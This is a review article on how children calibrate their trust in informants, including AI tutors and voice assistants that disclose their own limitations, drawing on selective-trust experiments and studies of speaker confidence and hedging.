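# How Children Calibrate Trust in AI Informants That Disclose Their Own Limitations

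## What calibrated trust in an AI means for a child

Children learn most of what they know from what others tell them, and those others now include voice assistants, chatbots, AI tutors, robots and talking toys. These machines are often right and sometimes wrong, and they can sound equally sure either way. Many now give some notice of this through small print under the chat window, a hedge before an answer, or a reminder that the user is talking to a computer. Research on trust calibration in children examines how such notices affect what children believe. Children might keep believing the right answers and start doubting the wrong ones, or they might believe everything, reject everything, or misunderstand the notice. The research draws on a long line of experiments in developmental psychology about whom children believe, and on engineering studies of when people should rely on automated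 machinery.

The psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman report in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children’s Trust in Technology* (2026) that by age 7, children often prefer a technological source to a peer or a teacher for factual information. Girouard and Gelman call smart speakers and chatbots "limited informants" because these sources contain only what people have put into them and make errors while sounding official.

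A nine-year-old writing about the planets might ask an AI tutor how many moons Saturn has. The tutor replies that it is not sure, but it thinks the number is 146. Astronomers keep finding new moons, so the figure may well be out of date. The child can write down 146, leave the line blank, or look the number up. She may also conclude that the tutor is honest, not very clever, or broken. The best reaction for her depends on how often the tutor is wrong when it says it is unsure, which she has no direct way of knowing.

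### Trust, and the behaviour that shows it

An informant is any person or device that tells a child something the child has not found out alone, such as the tutor, a teacher or a talking bear. Selective trust means believing some informants more than others, based on cues such as past accuracy. Young children are initially inclined to believe what people tell them, so psychologists look for selectivity by making two informants disagree. *Development of strategic social information seeking* describes the usual procedure. Children watch two informants who differ in, say, accuracy, and then face an unfamiliar problem, such as naming a strange object. In an "ask" question, the child chooses whom to consult. In an "endorse" question, the child hears both informants' answers and chooses between them. A child who keeps picking the informant with the better record is trusting selectively.

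Calibrated trust means believing an informant's answers more when they are more likely to be right and less when they are more likely to be wrong. Later writers take the term from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 engineering review that starts from people's failure to rely on automation appropriately. Overtrust is believing an informant more than its accuracy warrants, as when a child copies out every answer an AI tutor gives, hedged or not. Undertrust is believing it less than its accuracy warrants, as when a child gives up on a usually accurate tutor after one hedge. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) points out that overtrust can leave children with wrong information that they do not know to question, while undertrust can keep them from tools that would have helped them learn.

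A child's response to a single answer can't show whether their trust is calibrated, because a child who accepts an answer might be weighing the odds or might accept anything. An experimenter has to offer answers that differ in reliability and see whether the child's belief changes accordingly. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of adults using explainable AI, criticizes its own field on similar grounds. Calibration is a relation between trust and capability, yet many researchers still ask users for one overall rating. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) adds two properties from Lee and See's model. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity is how finely trust distinguishes between particular systems or situations. A child who relies on an AI tutor for spelling but is wary of it on astronomy has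 more specific trust than one who trusts "the computer", and responding to a hedge on one answer requires an even finer distinction.

Confusion is a different failure, in which a child misunderstands a disclosure or cannot use it when deciding what to believe. She might hear "I'm not sure" and think that the tutor did not catch her question. If she then writes down 146, she looks the same as a child who understood the hedge and ignored it. The only way to distinguish the two is to ask her what she thought the words meant.

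### Four kinds of disclosure

A disclosure is any statement by or about an AI system that tells the user about the system's limits. Disclosures now in use differ a good deal in what a child could learn from them.

A child who believes that computers never make mistakes can learn something from a general warning such as "I can make mistakes", and the warning might start a habit of checking. But because it applies equally to every answer, it doesn't help the child judge whether an answer about Saturn's moons is less reliable than the answer to seven times eight.

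Answer-level uncertainty applies to a single answer. Ozturk and colleagues gave students aged 8 to 18 a tool for building chatbots, with a "confidence" slider that changed how the chatbot worded its answers. At the low setting the chatbot hedged ("I'm not sure, but..."), at the middle setting it suggested that the user verify the answer, and at the high setting it asserted the answer outright. For the older students, a separate bar displayed the model's confidence in each response, so that they could notice a gap between sounding sure and being reliable. Any hedge is open to this gap, because a designer can change the wording without changing the accuracy.

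Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, call an informant calibrated when its expressed confidence reliably tracks its knowledge. A poorly calibrated informant may be overconfident, sounding sure even when it is wrong, or underconfident, sounding unsure even when it is right. Two informants that make the same number of errors can deserve different treatment, because a calibrated one is more likely to be right when it sounds confident. A child who heeds a tutor's every hedge may look careful, but her trust is not calibrated if the tutor hedges at random.

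When an informant says "I don't know" instead of answering, the child gains no belief, true or false, and learns that she must look elsewhere. Sometimes this is the only sound reply, as when a child asks how many leaves are on all the trees in the world. Psychologists call it virtuous ignorance when an informant admits to not knowing something that no one can know. But children may think less of an informant who gives an empty reply. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* found that children relied more on informative statements of unknown accuracy than on tautologies, which are always true but teach nothing. By age five, they also preferred the speakers who had made the informative statements. A tautology is not an admission of ignorance, so the result is only suggestive here, but a child may turn away from a tutor that often says "I don't know" to one that guesses.

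Some disclosures describe what the system is or lacks, such as "I am a machine and have no feelings." This could keep a child from expecting loyalty or affection from a device. It bears only indirectly on whether the system's factual answers are right, and a child could draw opposite conclusions from it, either that machines are exact and so the answer must be right, or that a thing without a mind cannot know anything. The specific abilities mentioned seem to matter. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 6- to 9-year-olds pictures of identical-looking robots and described one as able to understand and remember, another as able to feel happy or sad, and another as able to feel hunger and pain. Children trusted the robot that could understand over the one that could feel emotions in a factual task, but not in a social one. The experimenters gave these descriptions,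 and a child may not give the same weight to a robot's account of itself.

### Believing an answer and trusting the one who gives it

Trust in an AI can mean at least two things. Epistemic trust is believing what an informant says, and interpersonal trust is feeling that it is honest, kind and a friend. Most studies measure one or the other, and people can easily misreport a result about friendship as one about belief.

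Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, showed with human informants that young children can trust a person's promises less and still believe her factual claims. An experimenter told 75 children aged 3 and 4 that they could use the old crayons on the table or wait for better supplies from another room. She returned to one group with the promised supplies and to another with only an apology. She told a third group that she was keeping the best set for herself. She then offered each child one marshmallow now or two later. Children she had not let down waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900. Those who had received only an apology waited 535 seconds, and those she had treated selfishly waited 394. Both of these groups were also less generous when sharing coins with her. But when she and a stranger made conflicting claims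 about where an object was, her broken promises did not change how readily the children asked her or believed her.

*Epistemic or interpersonal* reports on a study of 134 children aged 5 to 7. The 7-year-olds relied on whichever characteristic mattered for the task, learning or sharing, but the 5-year-olds were less willing to learn from a mean informant. By contrast, the younger children in Pesch and Koenig's study kept learning and sharing separate even with an openly selfish adult. The results may differ because Pesch and Koenig's children had no evidence about anyone's accuracy, whereas the 5-year-olds had to weigh accuracy against niceness.

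As children grow, their interpersonal trust in machines and their trust in the information machines give may change in opposite directions. *Honest machines*, a review by researchers in Vienna, concludes that young children tend to treat machines as social beings, which may inflate interpersonal trust, while older children and adults are less swayed by social features but more likely to overtrust machines as sources of information.

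Robot researchers have often measured interpersonal trust. *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation* (van Straten, Kühne and colleagues, 2020) validated a four-item trust scale with 87 Dutch children aged 7 to 11. After meeting Nao, a small humanoid robot, each child rated how far she felt that she could trust Nao, that Nao could keep one of her secrets, that Nao was honest and that Nao was trustworthy. None of the items concerns whether Nao's answers are correct. If scores on this scale drop after a robot explains that it is only a machine, children may still believe its facts as much as before. *Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!* used a questionnaire about taking a robot's advice, following its suggestions and telling it secrets, so a single total would combine both kinds of trust. Children do not always separate the two. When *Technological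 and interpersonal trust in child-robot interaction* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2018) analysed how 87 children explained their trust in a robot, some gave technological reasons, some gave interpersonal ones, and others cited the robot's technical properties as grounds for interpersonal trust.

Behaviour is a better guide to belief than a questionnaire, though it is also ambiguous. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers define trust and reliance separately but measure both in much the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the AI. A child may write down 146 because she believes it or because she wants to finish her homework.

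### What a good hedge is worth

An invented example shows how much the kind of disclosure matters. A tutor gives 100 answers, 15 of which are wrong. It hedges on 20 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and states the other 80 flatly, of which 5 are wrong. A child can err by accepting wrong answers or by failing to accept right ones.

| What the child does | False beliefs gained | True answers lost |
|---|---|---|
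| Accepts everything | 15 | 0 |
| Rejects every hedged answer | 5 | 10 |
| Checks every hedged answer, successfully | 5 | 0 |
| Meets only a general warning and accepts half the answers at random | 7.5 on average | 42.5 on average |

The tutor hedges on 10 of its 15 wrong answers (67%) and 10 of its 85 right ones (about 12%), so a wrong answer is about 5.7 times as likely to come with a hedge as a right one. Overall, 15% of the tutor's answers are wrong, compared with 50% of the hedged answers and about 6% of the unhedged ones. A general warning accompanies every answer, right or wrong, so the ratio is 1. The chance of error stays at 15% for every answer, and the child can't tell which one to doubt.

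A child who rejects every hedged answer is not obviously better off than one who accepts everything. Both make 15 mistakes, because half of the 20 hedged answers were right. The first child rejects 10 right answers and accepts 5 wrong ones, while the second accepts 15 wrong ones. Which approach is better depends on which kind of mistake does more harm. Believing a wrong dose of medicine, for example, is worse than not learning a fact about Saturn. Checking the hedged answers has a clearer benefit, since it catches 10 of the 15 errors, while a child with only a general warning who checks 20 answers at random catches 3 on average. But the child needs a better source and the patience to use it, and will still miss the 5 errors that the tutor stated without hedging.

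An overall trust rating reveals little about whether a child heeds the tutor's hedges. In the same example, suppose two children each accept 85 of the 100 answers, which matches the tutor's accuracy. One accepts all 80 flat answers and 5 of the hedged ones at random, and on average gains 7.5 false beliefs and misses 7.5 true answers. The other picks her 85 without regard to the hedges, and on average gains 12.75 false beliefs and misses 12.75 true answers. Both could give the same reply when asked how much they trust the tutor.

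All of this assumes that the tutor is more likely to hedge when its answer is wrong, which researchers have to test for each real system. If the tutor placed its 20 hedges at random, about 3 would be on wrong answers and 17 on right ones, and a hedge would be no more informative than the general warning.

### From hearing a disclosure to using it

Even a well-placed hedge helps a child only if she notices it, understands it, remembers it and applies it to the answer. Small print is the hardest to notice, and a five-year-old may not be able to read it at all. A spoken "I think" is also easy to miss because it is so brief.

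Researchers can test directly whether children understand a description of a robot. In a follow-up study, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi asked children after each description whether the robot could feel things in its body, feel things in its heart and understand things with its mind. They corrected wrong answers, repeated the question up to twice, and excluded two children who still got one wrong. The ratings therefore come from children who understood the descriptions, some with the help of corrections that a child alone with a chatbot does not get.

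Studies of children's trust need to check separately what the children remember. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers had to weigh a speaker's confidence against a record of past accuracy. The experimenters then asked them which of the two speakers had been right about some familiar animals. Without that question, the experimenters could not have distinguished a child who forgot the record from one who remembered it but preferred confidence. How much a child has to remember also depends on the kind of disclosure. If an AI tutor gives a general warning at the start of a session, the child must still remember it at the fortieth answer. A hedge comes with the answer it qualifies, but the child may later repeat the answer without it, for example by telling a friend that Saturn has 146 moons and not mentioning that the tutor was unsure.

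To apply the disclosure, a child has to doubt the number 146 rather than the whole tutor or whatever it says next. The child then has to act on that doubt, for example by writing the number in pencil and looking it up. A child who can explain that AI makes mistakes but still copies 146 in ink has not taken this last step.

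## Laboratory experiments with people who give right or wrong answers

Since the early 2000s, psychologists have tested how children act on doubts about an informant by showing them adults who name things correctly or incorrectly. Researchers later used the same method with robots and voice assistants, so much of the work on children and machines has the same strengths and gaps.

### The two-informant experiment

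Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, used a typical version. A child watches short films of two women at a table, one in a pink shirt and one in a yellow shirt. A man puts a familiar object, such as a brush, between them and asks each woman to name it. One says it's a brush and the other says it's a plate. The experimenter stops the film, repeats both answers and asks the child for the right name, which confirms that the child can tell who was wrong. After four such objects, the experimenter asks which woman was not very good at answering.

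Then the man brings out objects that few children could name, such as a toilet flapper. The child chooses which woman to ask, hears the two women give different made-up names, "fep" and "riff", and then chooses between the names. Nothing about the object favours either name, so a child who ignores how accurate the women were earlier should side with each about half the time. The experimenters also vary which woman is accurate, so that a preference for pink shirts cannot explain the result.

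*Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004) reported an early experiment of this kind with 3- and 4-year-olds. Children who correctly picked out the reliable or unreliable person across two tasks then preferred the reliable person's names for new objects. *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reported three experiments with 119 preschoolers. The 4-year-olds asked and believed the accurate person more often than the inaccurate one, but the 3-year-olds did not. Both ages preferred a person who knew the names of things to one who admitted that she didn't.

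The 3-year-olds failed partly because they had trouble keeping track of the two women. Pasquini and colleagues referred to each woman by the colour of her shirt, kept her in the same seat and showed four familiar objects instead of three. With those changes, 3-year-olds also favoured a woman who was always right over one who was always wrong.

### Counting mistakes

People are rarely right every time or wrong every time, so Pasquini and colleagues varied how many of the four familiar objects each woman named correctly. They tested 41 children aged 3 and 4 in one experiment and 57 in another. The table gives the share of choices that went to the more accurate woman. An asterisk marks a share that guessing could easily explain.

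| Right answers, better against worse informant | Age 3, asked her | Age 3, believed her | Age 4, asked her | Age 4, believed her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% against 0% | 70% | 67% | 84% | 88% |
| 100% against 25% | 65% | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| 75% against 0%, first experiment | 61%* | 50%* | 85% | 80% |
| 75% against 0%, second experiment | 58%* | 55%* | 72% | 69% |
| 75% against 25% | 49%* | 51%* | 53%* | 62% |

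The 4-year-olds believed the more accurate woman more often in every pairing, though only narrowly when both women had a mixed record. The 3-year-olds did so only when one woman had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues infer that 3-year-olds trust everyone at first and stop trusting anyone who makes a mistake, so two women who have both made mistakes seem equally bad to them. Some children, mostly 3-year-olds, objected to choosing the worse of the two because neither had been very good.

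Corriveau, Meints and Harris (2009), in *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy*, compared accurate and inaccurate informants with a neutral one, who had been neither right nor wrong. Three-year-olds preferred the neutral person to an inaccurate one but did not prefer an accurate person to the neutral one. They seemed to take accuracy for granted and notice only errors. Four-year-olds also gave credit for right answers.

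The 4-year-olds' choices fit two rules equally well, one based on the number of mistakes each informant made and the other on the proportion of her answers that were wrong. The experiments can't distinguish the two because both women always named four objects. With an AI tutor, the rules could give opposite results. Suppose the tutor has answered 100 questions and got 5 wrong, while a classmate has answered 4 and got 2 wrong. A child who counts mistakes will prefer the classmate, while a child who tracks the error rate will prefer the tutor, which is wrong 5% of the time against the classmate's 50%. Only the child who tracks the error rate has calibrated trust, because the other will trust the tutor less as its mistakes add up, even if its error rate stays the same.

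Pasquini and colleagues proposed a test of which rule children use. One informant would be right on four objects out of eight and another on none out of four. Both would make four mistakes, so a child who counts only mistakes should have no preference between them.

Children can keep either kind of tally only if they can check the answers. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* points out that a child can track accuracy only if the informant has a record and the child knows the truth independently. The films provide the record, and any 4-year-old can see that a spoon is not a duck. A child who asks a tutor how many moons Saturn has usually can't tell whether the answer is right.

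### When the accurate person is not the nice one

*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) reports three meta-analyses of 51 studies (88 experiments) of children aged 3 to 6. One covered informants who differed in knowledge, such as past accuracy, and another covered informants who differed in social characteristics. Children favoured the better informant in both, with medium-to-large effects. Four-year-olds were more likely than 3-year-olds to believe the knowledgeable informant.

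The remaining meta-analysis covered experiments in which children chose whether to believe a knowledgeable person with negative social characteristics or a less knowledgeable person with positive ones. Three-year-olds did not reliably believe the more knowledgeable person, but children aged 4 to 6 consistently did.

An earlier review, *Children's Selective Trust* (Tong, Wang and Li, 2019), suggests that this preference may be fragile. It collected effect sizes for past accuracy, measured in standard deviations from chance. The median effect on whether children believed the accurate informant was 0.61 at age 3 and 0.96 at age 4. When the informants also differed in social ways, the median for young children fell to −0.17 for believing the accurate informant and −0.03 for asking them. Accuracy therefore gave the informant no advantage in the typical experiment of that kind. Pooling younger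 and older children may account for some of the difference from the later meta-analysis, where the result depended on the children's age.

Tong, Wang and Danovitch suggest that children may also have different motives for asking someone a question and for believing an answer. A child might ask someone she likes but believe someone else who knows more. A study that records only which robot or person a child asks could therefore miss what she believes.

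### The pull of being told

Other experiments show less selectivity, with young children believing people who have just misled them. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010) had 3-year-olds search for a hidden sticker. An experimenter told some children that it was in one place when it was in another. For the others, she put an arrow on the empty location and said nothing about the place. All the children looked in the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow quickly learned to search in the opposite place, but those who heard the false statement kept being misled. The same person misled both groups, so something about being told, rather than general trust in her, made the false information harder to discount.

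This is consistent with the two-informant results. A child who hears two women disagree can reject one woman's word and still believe the other, whereas the sticker game had only one person to believe.

The bias weakens with age but persists after children start school. In *Testimony Bias Lingers Across Development Under Uncertainty* (Plate, Shutts and colleagues, 2021), 102 children aged 4 to 9 played a computer game in which a coin lay behind one of eight rocks. One rock hid the coin in 70% of the 200 rounds, which the children had to discover for themselves. Before each choice, a pointing hand showed the rock that an adult in another room supposedly recommended. The advice was right 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

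A child who always followed advice that was right half the time would win about 50 coins in 100 rounds, compared with 70 if she ignored it and always chose the best rock. The children who received this advice still followed it in 65% of rounds. Plate and colleagues compared each child's choices with five possible strategies and found that simply following the adult best described half of these children. The younger children gave the advice more weight than the older ones.

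In a second experiment, 89 other children saw a meaningless patch of pixels in place of the hand. The experimenter said the shapes came from the computer and that she wasn't sure why they were showing up.

| How often the cue was right | Followed the adult's advice | Followed the meaningless shape |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 19% |
| 50% | 65% | 52% |
| 90% | 92% | 86% |

Plate and colleagues also see a testimony bias in the 10% group, because children followed the advice twice as often as it was right. But children agreed with the meaningless shape almost as often, so this bias can explain little of that result. The evidence for it is clearer in the middle row, where children could not easily tell whether the advice was worth taking. However, the shape was a poor stand-in for an AI, because it was a supposed glitch that nobody presented as a source of advice.

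Children also adjusted when an adviser's accuracy changed. In a third experiment, with 129 children, the advice went from 90% right to 10% right halfway through, or the reverse, with no warning. When the adviser started out good, 92% of the children were best described as following her before the switch. Afterwards, 68% were choosing mainly by where the coins had appeared. Younger children were slower to revise their first impression, although Plate and colleagues caution that the age effects were small. Children had more trouble when the adviser was right half the time throughout, and that group followed her about as often at the end as at the beginning.

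### Thinking about people or keeping score

A child could choose the accurate woman by concluding that the other woman doesn't know the names of things and is therefore likely to be wrong again, which psychologists call trait reasoning. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has proposed a simpler mechanism based on attention. A wrong name conflicts with what the child can see, so she gradually attends less to the person who keeps saying wrong names, and later learns less from that person. A child could learn this way without forming any view of what either woman knows.

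The two explanations predict the same choices in the standard experiment. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020) separated them by reversing its order in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*. Forty-two 5-year-olds heard two women apply the word "Mido" to different objects, and only then heard one of the women start calling an apple a house. Her errors came too late to make the children pay her less attention while she was teaching the new word. Even so, 69% chose the object that the reliable woman had called the Mido, and 74% did so when they chose again from a sheet of paper that showed neither woman. Of the 29 children who chose the reliable woman's object the first time, 16 gave the speakers' reliability as their reason.

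In *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024) tracked children's eyes during the films. Thirty-six 5-year-olds looked at the accurate and inaccurate women for equally long, and their looking did not predict their choices. When the experimenter asked for the "toma", a name each woman had given to a different object, 26 chose the accurate woman's object. When he asked for a "blicket", a word neither woman had used, 25 chose the inaccurate woman's object, apparently reasoning that the accurate woman's object already had a name.

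These two studies make attention an unlikely explanation for what 5-year-olds do, but they do not settle what happens at 3, when children's choices are cruder. Shown the same films, 2-year-olds did not prefer the accurate woman. However, Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn from Others*, reviewed 63 papers with 6,525 participants and concluded that selective word learning was present even in the youngest samples. The disagreement may come partly from method, because many studies of toddlers use one informant instead of two.

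Children may use both quick impressions and slower reasoning to decide whom to trust, a dual-process account that Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) argue for in *The Development of Selective Trust*. Young children expect nice people to be knowledgeable and vice versa, as though they had formed one overall impression of each person. But from age 3, they also ask someone who is good at naming toys for a name, and take a broken toy to someone who is good at repairs. Children could form the overall impression quickly from early on, and add slower reasoning about particular abilities as they grow. If so, giving a child something else to remember while she chooses should disrupt the reasoning more than the impression.

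Studies looking for the mental skill behind the slower process have had mixed results. Koenig and Harris suspected that 3-year-olds struggle with inaccurate people because they do not yet grasp that someone can sincerely believe something false. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with a crayon box that held candles, asking children what a friend who had never seen inside would expect to find. After allowing for age, they found that children's answers did not predict whom they trusted, and 18 children who got every question wrong still favoured accurate informants more often than chance. Jaswal, Pérez-Edgar and colleagues (2014), in *Can't stop believing*, did find a link with self-control among 58 children aged 2½ to 3½. Those who kept deferring to an adult who contradicted what they had just seen also had more trouble holding back a habitual response in other tasks. This is consistent with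 the idea that children believe what they are told by default and need effort to doubt it.

*Savvy or haphazard?* found that among 176 children aged 3 to 6, performance on one selective-learning task was mostly unrelated to performance on another, and neither understanding of minds nor self-control predicted performance. Perhaps there is no single skill of judging informants, but short tasks are also noisy. A child who guesses on four two-way choices will get at least three right 31% of the time, so a group can show a real preference even when nobody can tell which children have it.

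### One source alone

The two-informant experiment shows which person a child trusts more, but not how much the child trusts either one. Suppose one child, meeting each woman alone, would accept 95% of what the accurate woman says and 90% of what the inaccurate woman says, while another child would accept 60% and 10%. Both children may side with the accurate woman every time, even though the first places far too much trust in someone who misnames familiar objects. A child who uses an AI tutor at home often has only one answer and no other to compare it with.

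Much of children's apparent distrust of an inaccurate person disappears when nobody else offers a conflicting answer. *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants* (Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu, 2014) reports this finding from a study of 182 children aged 3 and 4. In *Young Children's Reliance on Information From Inaccurate Informants*, Kim and colleagues (2017) found that children were as likely to extend a new word to other objects when an inaccurate speaker had taught it as when an accurate one had. The children also expected other people to use the inaccurate speaker's words. The rule that one mistake makes a person untrustworthy therefore seems to describe how 3-year-olds choose between people, but they don't necessarily reject what an inaccurate person says. The pattern may differ for machines, since in *Living in a digital ecology* 3- and 4-year-olds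 kept trusting inaccurate people but not inaccurate robots or voice assistants.

Schmid and colleagues point out that single-informant experiments have their own weakness. A toddler may learn less from an adult who calls an apple a dog because the bizarre situation unsettles her, even if she has not judged the adult. This is a problem for studies that find less learning from an inaccurate person, but less of a problem for Kim and colleagues, who found no difference.

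Children are more sceptical of a lone informant when they have evidence of their own. In *Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations* (Bridgers et al., 2016), an adult told preschoolers which of two blocks was better at setting off a machine, and the children then saw results that favoured the other block. When that other block worked every time, most children went with what they had seen. Their judgements varied with the adult's confidence and the strength of the contrary evidence. Children who had seen evidence against the adult were also less likely to try a new block she recommended than children who had seen none. This behaviour comes closer to calibrated trust than that in the naming experiments, because the children's belief in one person rose and fell with the evidence.

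Other researchers have tested children's trust in a single informant outside the laboratory. In Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025), *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, a female stranger entered a kindergarten room, gave the right or wrong names for the child's parents, and invited the child to come to a car for a gift. Among 3- and 4-year-olds, 69% went with her when the names were right and 57% when they were wrong, a difference that chance could explain. Among 5- and 6-year-olds, 47% went with her when the names were right and only one child did when they were wrong. Each group had about 15 children, so the percentages are rough. *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger*, a larger study with 240 participants, also found children less willing to leave with a stranger who had her facts wrong. But getting a mother's name wrong suggests that the stranger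 may be lying about knowing the family, so refusing to go with her shows interpersonal distrust at least as much as doubt about her facts.

A child's stated answer can differ from what she believes. In *The Quest for Truth* (2025), between 29% and 43% of the children who tested a surprising claim still agreed with the experimenter who had made it, even after seeing that it was false. The percentage depended on which kind of experimenter they had met. Jaswal and Kondrad (2016), in *Why Children Are Not Always Epistemically Vigilant*, argue that children may go along with an unreliable person for reasons unrelated to finding out the truth, such as being polite or wanting the game to continue. Watching whether a child checks a claim when she has the chance can reveal a doubt that she does not voice.

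## Laboratory experiments with people who hesitate or say they do not know

The women who misnamed brushes and spoons always sounded sure of themselves, but in other experiments the speaker hesitates, says she is guessing, or admits she doesn't know. These experiments are the closest human parallel to an AI that discloses its limits. Two-year-olds already prefer to copy people who look confident, and 4-year-olds can tell "I know" from "I think" or "I guess" (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020, *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*). Children take much longer to learn that a speaker's doubt can be a reason to trust her.

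### When doubt costs the speaker

Preschoolers learn less from people who sound unsure. *Children’s developing capacity to calibrate the verbal testimony of others with observed* (McLoughlin, Finiasz and colleagues, 2021) reports that 4-year-olds in Sabbagh and Baldwin's *Learning words from knowledgeable versus ignorant speakers* (2001) were more likely to link a new word to an object when the speaker seemed to know the object's name. *Trust comes when you admit what you don’t know* (Kushnir, Sobel and Sabbagh, 2022) describes related work that recorded electrical activity in children's brains. In that work, 4-year-olds learned a new word in one go from a confident adult. When the adult said she wasn't sure but thought the thing had a certain name, they remembered the event but did not learn the word. This reaction protects children from learning wrong guesses, but it also means they miss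 the word when the guess is right.

Mills and colleagues (2011) found that children also avoid asking an ignorant person when someone better informed is available, according to *Is it OK if Alexa doesn’t know?* (Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that children in such studies often treat an ignorant person much like one who is wrong.

In *Preschoolers’ Evaluations of Ignorant Agents are Situation-Specific*, Varhol, Kushnir and Koenig (2019) tested whether children hold ignorance itself against a speaker. They compared an ignorant woman with one who had revealed nothing about what she knew, because an experiment with a better-informed alternative can't answer this question. Forty-one children aged 3½ to almost 5 watched one woman say she didn't know what a ball, a cup and a shoe were called, while the other only exchanged greetings. The children then had to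 find out what some unfamiliar objects were called and what they were for.

When they wanted a name, children asked the ignorant woman only 32% of the time, and they accepted her names just as rarely. In the remaining cases, some children chose neither woman and instead said they were unsure or made up a name. When they wanted to know what an object was for, they asked the ignorant woman 46% of the time and believed her 51% of the time, both close to chance. They also shared stickers equally between the two women, believed either one about where a toy was, and didn't think that the ignorant woman knew less overall. The children seem to have doubted her only on the subject where she had admitted ignorance.

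Admitting ignorance may also damage a speaker's credibility less than making a mistake. Kushnir and colleagues describe an experiment in which 4-year-olds each met a single adult, who either said she didn't know the names of a ball, a book and a cup or got them wrong, for example by calling the ball a shoe. The children still learned from the adult who had admitted ignorance, including new words, but not from the one who had made mistakes. They didn't trust the inaccurate adult even to say where a toy was when they knew that she could help them find it. By contrast, Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu reported that 3- and 4-year-olds believed an inaccurate person as long as nobody contradicted her. It is unclear how reliably preschoolers reject a lone speaker who makes mistakes, but they seem fairly forgiving of one who says "I don't know".

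### Checking confidence against knowledge

A speaker who hedges and then answers can still be wrong, unlike one who only says "I don't know," so a listener has to decide whether the hedge makes the mistake more forgivable. Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, tested this with adults and with 5- and 6-year-olds. As Birch and colleagues describe the procedure, participants heard two witnesses to an accident in which someone hit a ball through a window. Both witnesses said they knew who had done it, but one named Tyler and the other named Kenny. Both also said they knew that it had been sunny. One said she knew that the ball was red, while the other said that "maybe" it was blue.

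At this point, both children and adults tended to believe the witness who was sure of everything. They then learned that it had been sunny but that the ball was white. Each witness had made one mistake, but only the cautious one had signalled that she was unsure about the statement she got wrong. Adults now sided with her, while children still believed the witness who had been sure of everything. Children also failed to take this difference between witnesses into account in a follow-up experiment on learning new words. Adults who had to do another task at the same time also preferred the more confident witness, so comparing confidence with accuracy seems to take mental effort.

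Young children do not always trust a confident speaker over a hesitant one. The psychologist Patricia Brosseau-Liard recruited 96 four- and five-year-olds for *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, according to the University of British Columbia's news service (UBC, 2014). One speaker confidently told them that whales live in the ground, and another hesitantly said that whales live in the water. Each then named an unfamiliar animal in the same manner. Four-year-olds chose between the names at random, but five-year-olds preferred the hesitant speaker's. Because she had been right about the whales, the older children may have ignored her hesitation and followed her record.

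Birch and colleagues separated justified from unjustified confidence by controlling what each speaker could see. In their largest experiment, 502 children aged 3 to 12 watched two women say which animal was pictured inside each of four covered boxes. One woman sounded certain and the other hesitated. For some children, both women had looked inside, so the confident one had reason to be sure. For the others, neither woman had looked, and the experimenter told the children that both answers were wrong. The experimenter did this because children in early trials had suggested the confident woman must have peeked. Both women then looked at pictures of unusual animals and named them confidently. The table shows how often children asked or believed the woman who had been confident about the boxes.

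| Age | Both women had looked inside | Neither woman had looked inside |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 53% | 51% |
| 5–6 | 57% | 48% |
| 7–12 | 55% | 51% |

From age 5, children chose the confident woman less often when she had no grounds for her confidence. The effect was small. They chose her about 50% of the time, so they no longer favoured her, but they did not prefer the woman who had rightly hesitated either. Their opinions of which woman was smarter changed more. The odds that Birch and colleagues report imply that about 72% of children thought the confident woman was smarter when both women had looked, compared with about 54% when neither had. This difference emerged shortly before age 5 and grew with age.

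Birch and her colleagues then ran two smaller experiments to find out whether children were avoiding overconfidence or rewarding justified doubt. In one, 84 children aged 4 to 8 watched two confident women, only one of whom had looked inside the boxes. The children chose the woman who had looked 58% of the time when learning about new animals, and 73% said she was smarter. In the other, 76 children aged 5 to 8 watched two hesitant women, only one of whom had good reason to hesitate, because she had not looked. Even the 7- and 8-year-olds had no reliable preference.

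Birch and her colleagues conclude that children become wary of unjustified confidence at around 4 or 5 but don't learn to value justified hesitation until some time after 8. They are cautious about the later age, because a woman who hesitates after looking might also have good reason to, if what she saw was unclear. Two tendencies may also have cancelled out. The woman with good reason to hesitate had seen nothing, so a child who generally prefers people who have seen things would have favored the other woman.

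### Why children failed with the witnesses and succeeded with the boxes

Birch and colleagues suggest two reasons why their 5-year-olds noticed unjustified confidence when those in the witness study did not. First, the witness story depended on a single statement about the colour of a ball, while the films showed four boxes. Second, children watching the films knew straight away whether a woman had grounds for what she said, while those who heard the witness story learned the ball's colour afterwards and had to reconsider how sure each witness had sounded. Schütte and colleagues' 5-year-olds did reconsider an earlier statement once the speaker had made mistakes, but they had to consider only her accuracy, not her confidence.

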